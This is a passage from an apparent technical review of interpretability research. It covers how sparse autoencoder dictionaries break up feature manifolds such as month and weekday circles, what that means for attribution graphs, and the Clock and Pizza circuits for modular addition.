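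### A head that looks back two months

A small example shows what equivalence would mean. Suppose a model places dates on a circle of radius 1, with mid-January at 0 degrees, mid-February at 30 and so on round the year. Twelve dictionary features point at the middles of the twelve months. An attention head looks for dates two months before the current one. It rotates the earlier date forward by φ = 60 degrees and takes the inner product with the current date. If the current date is at the angle of feature i and the earlier date is at the angle of feature j, the score is

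cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − φ)

In terms of features, the head is a table of 12 × 12 = 144 scores. Here is part of it, with the current month on the left and the earlier month along the top:

| | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jan** | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| **Feb** | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **Mar** | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| **Apr** | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

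Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, because the score depends only on the difference between the two angles.

We get the table from the geometric description by putting the twelve angles and φ into the formula. We can get φ from the table with only two of its 144 entries, both in the January column. The January row gives cos φ = 0.50, and the April row, which is 90 degrees further on, gives sin φ = 0.87. Only 60 degrees fits both.

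This assumes that we know the features' angles, but the table contains those as well. Take any two rows i and k, multiply their entries column by column, and add up the twelve products. The result is always

6 cos(θᵢ − θₖ)

which gives the angle between the two features. Even if the features had no labels and came in random order, we could reconstruct the circle from the table, up to its mirror image. Mendel had objected that a dictionary leaves out how its features are arranged. In this example the weights between the features contain the arrangement. However, Mendel's remark about a model's weights applies here too, since a table can contain the order of the months without explaining it.

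The geometric description is shorter, but not 144 times shorter, because both descriptions must specify where the features or the circle lie in activation space. In a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve feature directions take 12,000 numbers and the table takes 144, for a total of 12,144. The plane containing the circle takes 2,000 numbers, the months' angles take 12 and the rotation takes 1, for a total of 2,013. The advantage grows with each additional head that uses the circle. For example, a head that looks back five months adds 144 numbers to the feature description and one to the geometric description.

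One angle is enough only because the head rotates the circle exactly. The toy counting curve has the same kind of regularity, which Gurnee and colleagues prove in an appendix. Their proof relies on the desired similarity between two counts depending only on how far apart they are, so moving every count up by one leaves all the similarities unchanged.

If a model's representation lacks this regularity, the geometric description would need a separate entry for each position, much like the table, so it would avoid little of the complexity tax.

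### What one prompt shows

An attribution graph includes only the features that are active on its prompt. Suppose the current date is the end of March, at 75 degrees, and the earlier date is mid-January. The March and April features each have an activation of about 0.52, and the January feature has an activation of 1. If we split the head's score into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues do, we get two terms:

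- March and January: 0.52 × 1 × 1.00 = 0.52
- April and January: 0.52 × 1 × 0.87 = 0.45

They add up to 0.97, which is also the cosine of 75 − 0 − 60 = 15 degrees. The graph is correct but shows only three features and two of the table's 144 entries. A prompt about the end of September and mid-July would give the same two numbers for three different features. The two graphs would have no date features in common, and either could come from a head that had memorised a few pairs of months. At most two features are active at each position, so seeing the whole table would take at least 36 prompts.

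The common rule is in the global weights, which are the same on every prompt. Researchers had read such rules from weights before. In the vision model InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found families of neurons that detect rotated or recoloured versions of the same thing. The weight between two neurons depended, at least approximately, on how they were related:

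W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here T is a transformation, such as a rotation, that applies to both neurons. In one circuit, colour detectors excite detectors for the same hue in the next layer, tend to inhibit those for slightly different hues, and have almost no effect on those for very different ones. This one rule covers the whole family of detectors, and the units are still neurons. However, the researchers chose these neurons for their clean weights.

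Interference between features that share the residual stream makes language models harder to read this way. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding this interference was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, so limiting each graph to a single prompt was a deliberate trade-off. They think interference may be the fundamental obstacle to explaining a model's circuits globally, and they consider several ways to define it. One compares the observed weights with the ideal weights that superposition has distorted. Another counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the model's predictions worse.

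The month table shows why the definition matters. An analyst who thinks the head's function is to link March with January might dismiss the 0.87 for March and February as interference and keep only the twelve entries of 1.00. The resulting lookup table would not show the rotation, and it would give wrong scores for intermediate dates, such as 0.52 instead of 0.97 for the end of March and mid-January.

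*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 follow-up, applies the test based on predictions to a one-layer transformer. Writing out every weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Removing the least effective 85 per cent of these weights raised the model's loss by only 0.1 nats, but left about 50 million, 17 times the original number of parameters. The researchers suspect that a better set of units would allow a sparser description. The result gives some idea of how large the complexity tax can be, but doesn't show how much of the excess comes from manifolds that the dictionary has broken up.

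### Where the descriptions come apart

The month example is equivalent by construction. In a real model the equivalence can fail in at least four ways.

One gap in the feature description is reconstruction error. This error is small for the character count, but Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. Gaps can also be systematic. Gurnee and colleagues found features for short, medium and long tokens, but none of them is active on some common tokens. They suspect that each of those tokens has its own feature, which includes its length. An analyst would have to find all of these exceptions to describe token length fully in terms of features.

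A feature can also depend on several variables. Three of the features that Gurnee and colleagues examined are active between about 20 and 45 characters into a line, but one responds at every line width, another more strongly on wide lines, and the third more strongly close to the limit. An analyst who labelled all three "20 to 45 characters" would get the interactions wrong. By contrast, each point on the curve is an average over all line widths, which hides any effect of width on how the model represents the count. A surface with both count and width as coordinates could include that effect, but it would be a longer description.

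Arithmetic has a similar mismatch, in which the feature description contains something that the geometric one leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues describe their addition features as essentially coarse and fine versions of the clock-like method that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. But some important features, such as those for sums that start with 95, don't correspond to waves with the periods in that account. Ameisen and colleagues take this as a sign that the helix is only approximate.

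Interventions raise a different problem, because the twelve activations in the month example look like twelve separate controls but together set only two coordinates. If an experimenter turns on March and May at a strength of 1, their sum points at April and has a length of 1.73. Reversing the sign of January, as Ameisen and colleagues did with features for digits, produces July. The table still predicts the head's scores correctly, because the head is linear up to that point, but the features' labels are misleading. Later steps are nonlinear and may respond unpredictably to a vector much longer than any the model normally produces. Existing experiments may be too coarse to reveal such effects, since Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several features at once, tried a range of layers, and used the layer with the largest effect.

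Finally, there may be manifolds that nobody can parametrise. A character count has an obvious coordinate, but it is hard to say what coordinates would locate a model's expectation of the word "aluminum" among its other expectations. Gurnee and colleagues predict that the geometric structures models learn will generally have both a global set of coordinates and an approximation by discrete features, but their evidence comes from quantities they could calculate from the text. A Hacker News commenter on the paper remarked that a biologist would want more than one data point, and suggested testing conjectures about the geometry of other models. The later work on open models has tested for the curve, but hasn't compared the feature and geometric descriptions of the computation.

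### A summary or a new unit?

Someone who wants to keep features as the unit can accept that the geometric description is shorter. The rule in the month example describes the weights between features, just as the rule for hues described neurons, and summarising how parts behave doesn't replace the parts. Features also make it easy to record exceptions, such as a count feature that responds more strongly to wide lines. On this view, the complexity tax is mostly a criticism of looking at one prompt at a time, and the remedy is to get better at reading global weights.

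The opposing view is that a description that misses the rule doesn't yet explain the mechanism. The rule covers every date, including those nobody has traced, but a graph of the end of March doesn't cover September. Gurnee and colleagues used the geometry to predict correctly that there would be more boundary heads. Treating the 144 entries as separate interactions is also a problem. At most four numbers are needed to specify the head's effect on the plane, so training can't change the entry for March and January without changing others. The entries are therefore not parts of the mechanism if parts should be able to change independently.

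This last argument is hard to answer, but it supports the plane as a unit at least as well as the circle, because the head would have only four numbers to work with however the features were arranged in the plane. Treating the plane as the unit is closer to the later proposals for graphs whose nodes are blocks of directions.

Researchers who have since studied how dictionaries represent manifolds mostly accept that a group of features can capture one, but they put more weight on the difficulty of finding the group. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) concludes that a single feature gives only a narrow view of the concept and that only the whole group that tiles a manifold has geometric meaning. Goodfire similarly writes that autoencoders fragment a manifold's geometry more than they lose it, but that reassembling it takes a separate analysis and extra computing power.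 The month example didn't need this step because its twelve features were already separated from the rest of the dictionary, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had to find their ten among 10 million.

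## September 2025 to June 2026: how dictionaries break manifolds into pieces

Most nodes in an attribution graph are dictionary features, and a dictionary is the product of one training run with a particular size and sparsity. If another run would have cut the same manifold into different pieces, part of what the graph shows comes from the dictionary rather than the model. So whether features can serve as nodes for a variable like the weekday depends on how much stays the same when the dictionary changes. Most research on this question used sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Attribution graphs usually rely on transcoders or crosscoders, which are also sparse but are trained to predict different activations, so the results apply to circuits only by analogy.

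### No single right dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no equally good alternative), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to meet this standard.

To test whether the smaller dictionaries were complete, they added features from larger ones. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest features in the 768-feature dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536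 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there. Some of these resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, so Leask and colleagues suspected that they were combinations. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, and it rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more general ones. The parts of an Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model identified the feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the parts left almost 45 per cent of the variance in the directions unexplained, so the decomposition is far from complete.

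On a manifold, this kind of test can't distinguish a combination from an intermediate value. Suppose a larger dictionary has a feature halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the weekday circle. The second autoencoder could split it into those two parts, because its direction is the sum of theirs, scaled by 0.55. But the feature is just another position on the circle, as basic as Tuesday or Wednesday. There is therefore no clear way to choose atomic units for a circle, although looking for them makes sense for a feature like Einstein.

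Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. They studied only two models, left out the largest dictionaries and don't claim to know whether canonical units exist. Their results mean that two graphs of the same computation can have different nodes, but not that either graph is wrong.

Later studies tested whether a dictionary's features are unique by training the same kind of dictionary from several random starting points. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of features that were stable across runs was about 64 per cent with 64 features active per token, 56 per cent with 128, and close to zero with 256. Allowing more active features normally improves the reconstruction, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible nodes.

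The features that fail to reappear after retraining may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data with known low-dimensional features and found that different runs recovered the same subspaces but divided them into different directions. In language models, the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature had little effect and typically responded to rare surface patterns in the text. This is fairly good news for attribution graphs, because their most important nodes should reappear after retraining. However, a feature can also have little effect on its own because it overlaps with others, and removing all of them together could still change a lot.

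### Could one curve fill a dictionary?

The natural remedy for an incomplete dictionary is a larger one. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether the extra features would represent new concepts or only divide manifolds that were already represented more finely.

The sparsity penalty creates an incentive for finer division. Suppose a dictionary has evenly spaced features around a circle of radius 1 and reproduces each point exactly from the two nearest ones. The penalty is proportional to the sum of their activations:

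| Features on the circle | Average sum | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

When Michaud and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. Four features are enough to reconstruct the whole circle, and the others only reduce the sparsity penalty.

To see what this means for a whole dictionary, they assumed that each dictionary feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss is then

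Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which concept i is present and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that concept when it has nᵢ dictionary features. Training becomes a problem of dividing a fixed number of features among the concepts. If every concept is a single direction, each needs one feature, and the most common concepts come first.

A manifold can upset this order. Suppose a manifold is present on 10 per cent of tokens and n features reduce the loss on it to 1/√n. If it has ten features, an eleventh would lower the total loss by 0.1 × (1/√10 − 1/√11), or about 0.0015. Suppose also that a rare concept occurs on one token in 1,000 and has no feature yet. A single feature would cut the loss on it from 1 to 0.1, which lowers the total loss by 0.0009. The next feature therefore goes to the manifold, as does each one after it until the manifold has 15.

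Michaud and colleagues worked out the general case by borrowing a model of how neural networks scale. The frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each concept falls as n^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts that a dictionary covers grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covered 3 million concepts.

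Michaud and colleagues don't conclude that real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They estimated α at about 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of dictionary features for Gemma 2 2B, but this looks like a slip. The slope in their model is −(1+α), and the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Taken literally, these slopes would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. But as Michaud and colleagues point out, tiling would itself distort the frequencies, so the slopes are weak evidence either way.

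The number of features a manifold can absorb depends heavily on its geometry. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and some spheres could absorb at least 10,000 features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a concept varied in intensity, the loss stopped falling at about 2d features for a manifold in d dimensions, enough for one feature in each direction along each axis.

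The encoder may explain the difference. The weekday detectors described earlier, with activation ReLU(5 d·x − 4), work only at radius 1. If Tuesday's vector doubles in length, the Tuesday detector's activation rises from 1 to 6, and the Monday and Wednesday detectors switch on too. A simple threshold can't pick out an angle regardless of length. Since the weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie on a cone, where distance from the tip represents intensity, the reassuring case is probably the more realistic one.

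Michaud and colleagues also looked in real dictionaries for signs of extreme tiling, in which thousands of features cover one curve and neighbouring features are nearly parallel. Few features in the Gemma dictionaries had a near-parallel neighbour. In one dictionary where some did, none of these neighbours activated in over 250 million tokens. Near-parallel features were more common in dictionaries for the vision model InceptionV1, but they may have been duplicates. This test would miss moderate tiling. With one feature for each day of the week, for example, neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of only 0.62.

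Gurnee and colleagues replied with the counting curve from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The character count is active on nearly every token, so extra features should accumulate there if the worry is justified. But larger dictionaries tiled the curve much as smaller ones did, and the features that split did so by line width rather than into ever narrower ranges of the count.

This is good evidence against runaway tiling on that curve, and it means that a node for "35 to 55 characters" isn't an artifact of one dictionary. But the evidence covers only one curve, and because of the splitting, two dictionaries could still produce different nodes on the same prompt, for example if only one has a separate feature for wide lines.

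### Three ways to cover a manifold

In April 2026, researchers mostly at Goodfire published a more general account, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They start from what they call an additive mixture of manifolds. An activation vector is

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few concepts present

where mᵢ is a position on manifold i and fᵢ places that position in activation space. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of its own, and if every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers adopt this as a setting in which they can define terms precisely, and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

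A dictionary can reproduce such a manifold in three ways:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of features spans the manifold's subspace. The same features describe every position, and their activations act as coordinates.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold and is rarely active at the same time as the others.
- In dilution, several features are active at each position, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Many features are partly redundant, and no small group accounts for the whole.

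All three can reproduce the same vector v, and if they do, they have the same total effect on anything that reads v linearly. In an attribution graph, the edges from the manifold's features to a later node with reading vector e add up to

Σₛ aₛ (dₛ · e) = v · e

which doesn't depend on how the dictionary divides v. Suppose Wednesday contributes 3 to a later node. The edges might be:

| How the dictionary covers the week | Edges from active weekday features | Total |
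|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | 4, −1 | 3 |
| Shattering | 3 | 3 |
| Dilution | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, −0.5 | 3 |

An analyst who groups the right features into a supernode gets the same edge from all three dictionaries, provided the later node also stays the same. In this sense, the dictionaries preserve the geometry. But the individual edges support different explanations. Pruning relies on the edges' absolute values, which add up to 5, 3 and 4 in the three dictionaries, so the choice of dictionary can also affect which nodes remain in the finished graph.

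Shattering produces the tidiest graph for one prompt, with a single node that an analyst can label "Wednesday". Compact capture would make a rule for the whole week easier to see, because the same few nodes appear on every prompt and the edges between two captured manifolds form a small matrix. However, a coordinate may have no meaning on its own. A diluted manifold provides neither a tidy graph for one prompt nor an easy way to see the rule for the whole week.

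### What compact capture requires

The Goodfire paper proves that compact capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace. The theorem assumes that

- exactly k dictionary features span this subspace;
- no two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity above μ, where μ < 1/(2k − 1);
- the dictionary reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most ε.

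An idealised encoder then reproduces the whole manifold from those k features alone, with an error of the same order as ε.

These conditions are strict. For a circle, k is 2, so every pair of directions in the dictionary must be more than 70 degrees apart. For a curve in six dimensions, like the character count, they must be almost 85 degrees apart. Adjacent weekday detectors are only 51 degrees apart, so a dictionary that has tiled a manifold already violates the assumptions. The theorem shows that sparse coding will use a compact group if a suitable dictionary contains one, but it leaves open whether training will find such a dictionary.

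The idealised encoder is also better than a real one. It adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains what is left, whereas an autoencoder chooses them all in one step. It can also use negative activations, which an ordinary autoencoder can't. With non-negative activations, two features can reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions, so reconstructing a circle centred on the origin takes at least three features.

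Another kind of dictionary treats its entries as landmarks instead of directions, reconstructing each activation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. This can follow a single curve closely but fails when several manifolds are present at once. A landmark near the vector for "a Tuesday in March" specifies both the day and the month, so covering every combination would take 84 landmarks, while separate features for days and months would need 19. The paper proves that such landmarks cannot approximate the individual manifolds, so using them as circuit nodes would hide that day and month vary independently.

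### Forty-eight manifolds and one language model

To see what training does, the researchers built synthetic data in which they knew every manifold. They used eight shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and helices, made six versions of each, and placed all 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of positions on four of the manifolds. They then trained dictionaries of 512 features that kept only the k largest activations, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

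For each manifold, they kept only the few features whose directions best explained it and measured how much of the manifold's variance remained. With very few active features, the dictionaries shattered the manifolds. They captured the manifolds best with an intermediate number of active features, and increasing the number further led to dilution.

The best score came near k = 4, which is puzzling because the manifolds in the test span between two and three dimensions on average, so reproducing four of them exactly should take about ten active features. The test is also less crowded than a language model, since the dimensions of all 48 subspaces add up to about 126 and the space could hold them all without superposition. The synthetic results show that the three regimes exist and that sparsity moves a dictionary between them, but they don't predict where the boundaries lie in a real model.

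The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: the standard type with a penalty on activations, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. TopK keeps a fixed number of activations for each token, BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 features. They kept the dictionaries that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations and tested them on variables such as weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours.

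None of the five types achieved compact capture. As the researchers allowed more features for each manifold, the variance explained levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. They concluded that current dictionaries dilute manifolds. This is plausible, but the measurement is less clean than in the synthetic test because nobody knows exactly which part of a real model's activation vector belongs to the manifold. Some of the additional features may therefore describe other differences between the prompts.

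Some of the pieces also have sensible meanings. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a feature for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other. For calendar years, most dictionaries learned some features for the final digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The paper treats this as fragmentation of one curve. But Levy and Geva had found that models represent numbers partly through a separate circle for each digit, so these dictionaries may have found parts that the model uses.

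When the researchers compared dictionaries, the feature directions matched poorly, but the activation patterns on points from a given manifold matched well. This suggests that the dictionaries capture similar geometry even when their features differ, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding about subspaces. The result is partly expected, since any dictionary that accurately reconstructs the activations must preserve their geometry in some form. The practical question is whether an analyst can find the group of features that captures this geometry.

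### Finding the pieces again

Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle by grouping features with similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that this method is unreliable. Features that span a subspace may be almost perpendicular to each other, and those that cover distant parts of a curve needn't point the same way.

The researchers instead looked at which features are active together. They recorded each feature as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

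p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j depend on each other after controlling for the rest of the dictionary. Under compact capture, the features in a group are active together, so their couplings are positive. Under shattering, one feature replaces another, so the couplings are negative. A diluted manifold has both. An algorithm groups features with strong couplings of either sign, and the researchers then check whether each group's activations lie in a low-dimensional space.

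The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction did not separate them clearly. The test was small and used features the researchers had selected with labels. It doesn't overturn the earlier success with weekdays, but it shows that comparing features by direction alone can miss a group.

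Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama 3.1 8B. It also found an unanticipated group that tracks the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text. This is the paper's most encouraging result for circuit analysis, because it suggests a way to form supernodes for variables that an analyst hasn't thought of.

The researchers nevertheless call the method "a workaround, not a solution". Many features respond to more than one variable, which blurs the pattern of joint activity, and the groups can be only as good as the pieces in them. Dilution is the hardest case because its mixed couplings don't form clear communities, yet it is what they found in real dictionaries. Rare variables are also difficult. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 10,000 would be active together only about once in 100 million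 tokens, so it takes a great deal of text to tell whether such features exclude each other or are unrelated. Goodfire considers directions a useful tool but doesn't think regrouping them afterwards is the most efficient approach.

Even a correct group only lists which features belong together. To turn it into a node, an analyst still has to work out what position on the manifold means. To turn the node's edges into a mechanism, the analyst also has to work out how the model moves from one manifold to another.

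### Fewer active features, more pieces

In June 2026, Dalili and Mahdavi gave two mathematical reasons why dictionaries of single directions break a feature into pieces in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. One concerns what such a dictionary can represent, and the other concerns what training rewards.

Take a feature that occupies d dimensions and has length t, and suppose that at most k dictionary features can be active for it at once. If k is at least d, then d directions reproduce the feature exactly. If k is smaller, the number of directions needed to keep the error below ε is at least

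C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. For a fixed k and a fixed small error, this grows exponentially with the dimension d. The effect of k is just as dramatic. For a feature in six dimensions, halving the permitted error multiplies the lower bound as follows:

| Features active at once | The bound grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 1 (six directions are enough) |

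A dictionary that approximates points on a circle with one active direction at a time needs 16 lines through the centre to keep the error below 10 per cent, and 158 to keep it below 1 per cent. With two directions active at once, two lines are enough.

Splitting also makes a circuit harder to observe. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if each occurrence of a feature activates one of N directions, seeing every direction with probability 1 − δ takes at least (N − 1) log(N(1 − δ)/δ) occurrences. For 100 directions and a probability of 95 per cent, that is nearly 750 occurrences. An analyst who draws one graph per prompt would need at least that many prompts to see all the nodes.

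The exponential bound assumes that the feature fills a whole patch of the sphere in its subspace. An arc of a circle does this in a plane, but a curve that winds through six dimensions does not. The number of single directions needed to follow a curve grows only in proportion to its length divided by the permitted error, however many dimensions it passes through. This explains how ten features, usually two at a time, can follow the six-dimensional counting curve so closely. The bound therefore matters mainly for variables with many degrees of freedom, and much less for counts and calendar variables.

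Their other result concerns the penalty on activations and generalises the circle example described earlier. If perpendicular features already span the subspace, a penalty with weight λ shrinks each activation by λ, which leaves an error of λ along each axis. A new direction halfway between two axes picks up part of the error along both, so its inner product with the remaining error is λ√2. This exceeds λ, the penalty per unit of activation, so using the new direction lowers the loss. The same argument works for any other new direction in the subspace, even though the dictionary could already represent everything there. Training cannot settle on spare copies of the original features either, because turning one copy by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss.

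This can be reconciled with Michaud and colleagues' finding that training stops at about 2d features when intensity varies, though the two seem to conflict. Dalili and Mahdavi assume the best possible activations for each input, while Michaud and colleagues trained ordinary encoders, which may be unable to use the extra directions. The proof also applies only to the penalty on the size of activations, which TopK dictionaries don't have, and Dalili and Mahdavi say their analysis doesn't show that TopK training must fragment a feature.

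They did test TopK on synthetic data, in which each input combined four features of up to 16 dimensions. They counted how many dictionary features accounted for 90 per cent of the activity in each feature's subspace:

| Dimension of the feature | 64 active per input | 32 active per input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

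With 64 active, the counts are close to two per dimension, as Michaud and colleagues found. With 32 active, the largest features are spread across hundreds, but the dictionary also represents them less well, with the variance explained within their subspaces falling from 92.6 to 47.1 per cent. Some of the 647 therefore probably represent other things that happen to overlap with the subspace, and are not pieces of an accurate tiling.

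In a dictionary for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28 per cent of the group's total activation on those names. An attribution graph for a prompt about months could therefore contain many small nodes, much as the Goodfire researchers' account of dilution would predict. Dalili and Mahdavi address this by replacing single directions with blocks.

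Their measurements suggest that the fragmentation is usually much milder than the exponential bound might imply. When they clustered the features of published dictionaries by direction, the median cluster had 1.67 features for each dimension it spanned in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. The true numbers may be higher, because clustering by direction can miss parts of a manifold. But if they are near two, an analyst who can find a manifold's features will have only a handful of nodes to group.

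## 2026: two tests of whether computation follows the geometry

A dictionary could capture every manifold in one piece without showing whether the model uses their shapes when it computes. Two studies tested this on arithmetic, where researchers know the right answers and can list every input. One examined small networks trained only on modular addition and found that what had looked like two different circuits shared a single manifold. The other found that a language model places the months on a circle but doesn't use it to add months.

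### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 59. The networks they studied in most detail placed the numbers on circles but apparently added them in two different ways.

On a 12-hour clock, 2 is at 60 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The Clock method adds these angles, as in the account of the number helix, to get 150 degrees, the position of 5. This requires multiplication, which attention can do.

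The Pizza method averages the two vectors instead, which gives the midpoint between the two numbers. These are the midpoints for all the pairs that add up to 5:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint (degrees) | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 75 | 0.97 |
| 1 + 4 | 75 | 0.71 |
| 12 + 5 | 75 | 0.26 |
| 11 + 6 | 255 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 7 | 255 | 0.71 |
| 9 + 8 | 255 | 0.97 |

All six midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle of either direction along it gives 150 degrees, the position of 5. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to compute which pair of opposite slices a midpoint falls in. Neurons can approximate the doubling without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

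The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one network, accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network, the score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. They measured this dependence on a scale from 0 (strong) to 1 (none). A network with fixed, uniform attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. They concluded that the first used the Pizza method and the second the Clock, and that networks switched from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger.

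If that is right, it is bad news for the hope that similar networks learn similar circuits, since these learned from the same data.

### Many neurons, one disc

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied whole groups of neurons together and argue that the two circuits are the same (*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, 2025; ICLR 2026).

For each neuron, they recorded the input to its ReLU for all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers. A Fourier transform of these values shows the frequency at which the neuron's input repeats. They grouped neurons with the same frequency. Within a group, each pair of numbers becomes a point with one coordinate per neuron, and the 3,481 points form a manifold.

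Earlier work had found that a first-layer neuron's input is approximately

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers on the group's circle, and φ and φ′ are fixed phases that differ from neuron to neuron. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, this becomes

cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

The two brackets are the same for every neuron in the group, so two numbers determine all of the neurons' inputs. These numbers are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, so the points fill a flat disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the inputs depend on four numbers, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a projection of this torus. Neither case allows the Clock, in which the neurons would receive a wave in a + b.

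Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first checked this on networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the group of neurons they examined from each network, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a disc, even in the supposed Clock network. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first, formed a torus, with four components each explaining about 25 per cent of the variance.

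They then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. If the phases are equal, this peak falls where the two numbers are equal. They compared the types using a measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. It was 0.03 between networks with uniform and ordinary attention, but 0.17 to 0.29 between the side-by-side type and each of the others. The results were similar in deeper networks. Across 100 training runs each for networks with one, two and three layers, both attention types usually began with a disc and moved towards a circle, which, unlike the disc, has a hole.

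This large sample makes a strict division into Clock and Pizza networks hard to defend. But the word "equivalent" in the paper's abstract slightly overstates the similarity. "Nearly the same", from a heading in the results, fits the data better. All the differences between the two attention types were statistically significant. The two types also still differed strongly on average on another of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the output responds to small changes in each number, though neither measure could classify every network correctly. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also receive a wave in a + b in addition to the usual one, so attention does a little of the multiplying that the Clock requires.

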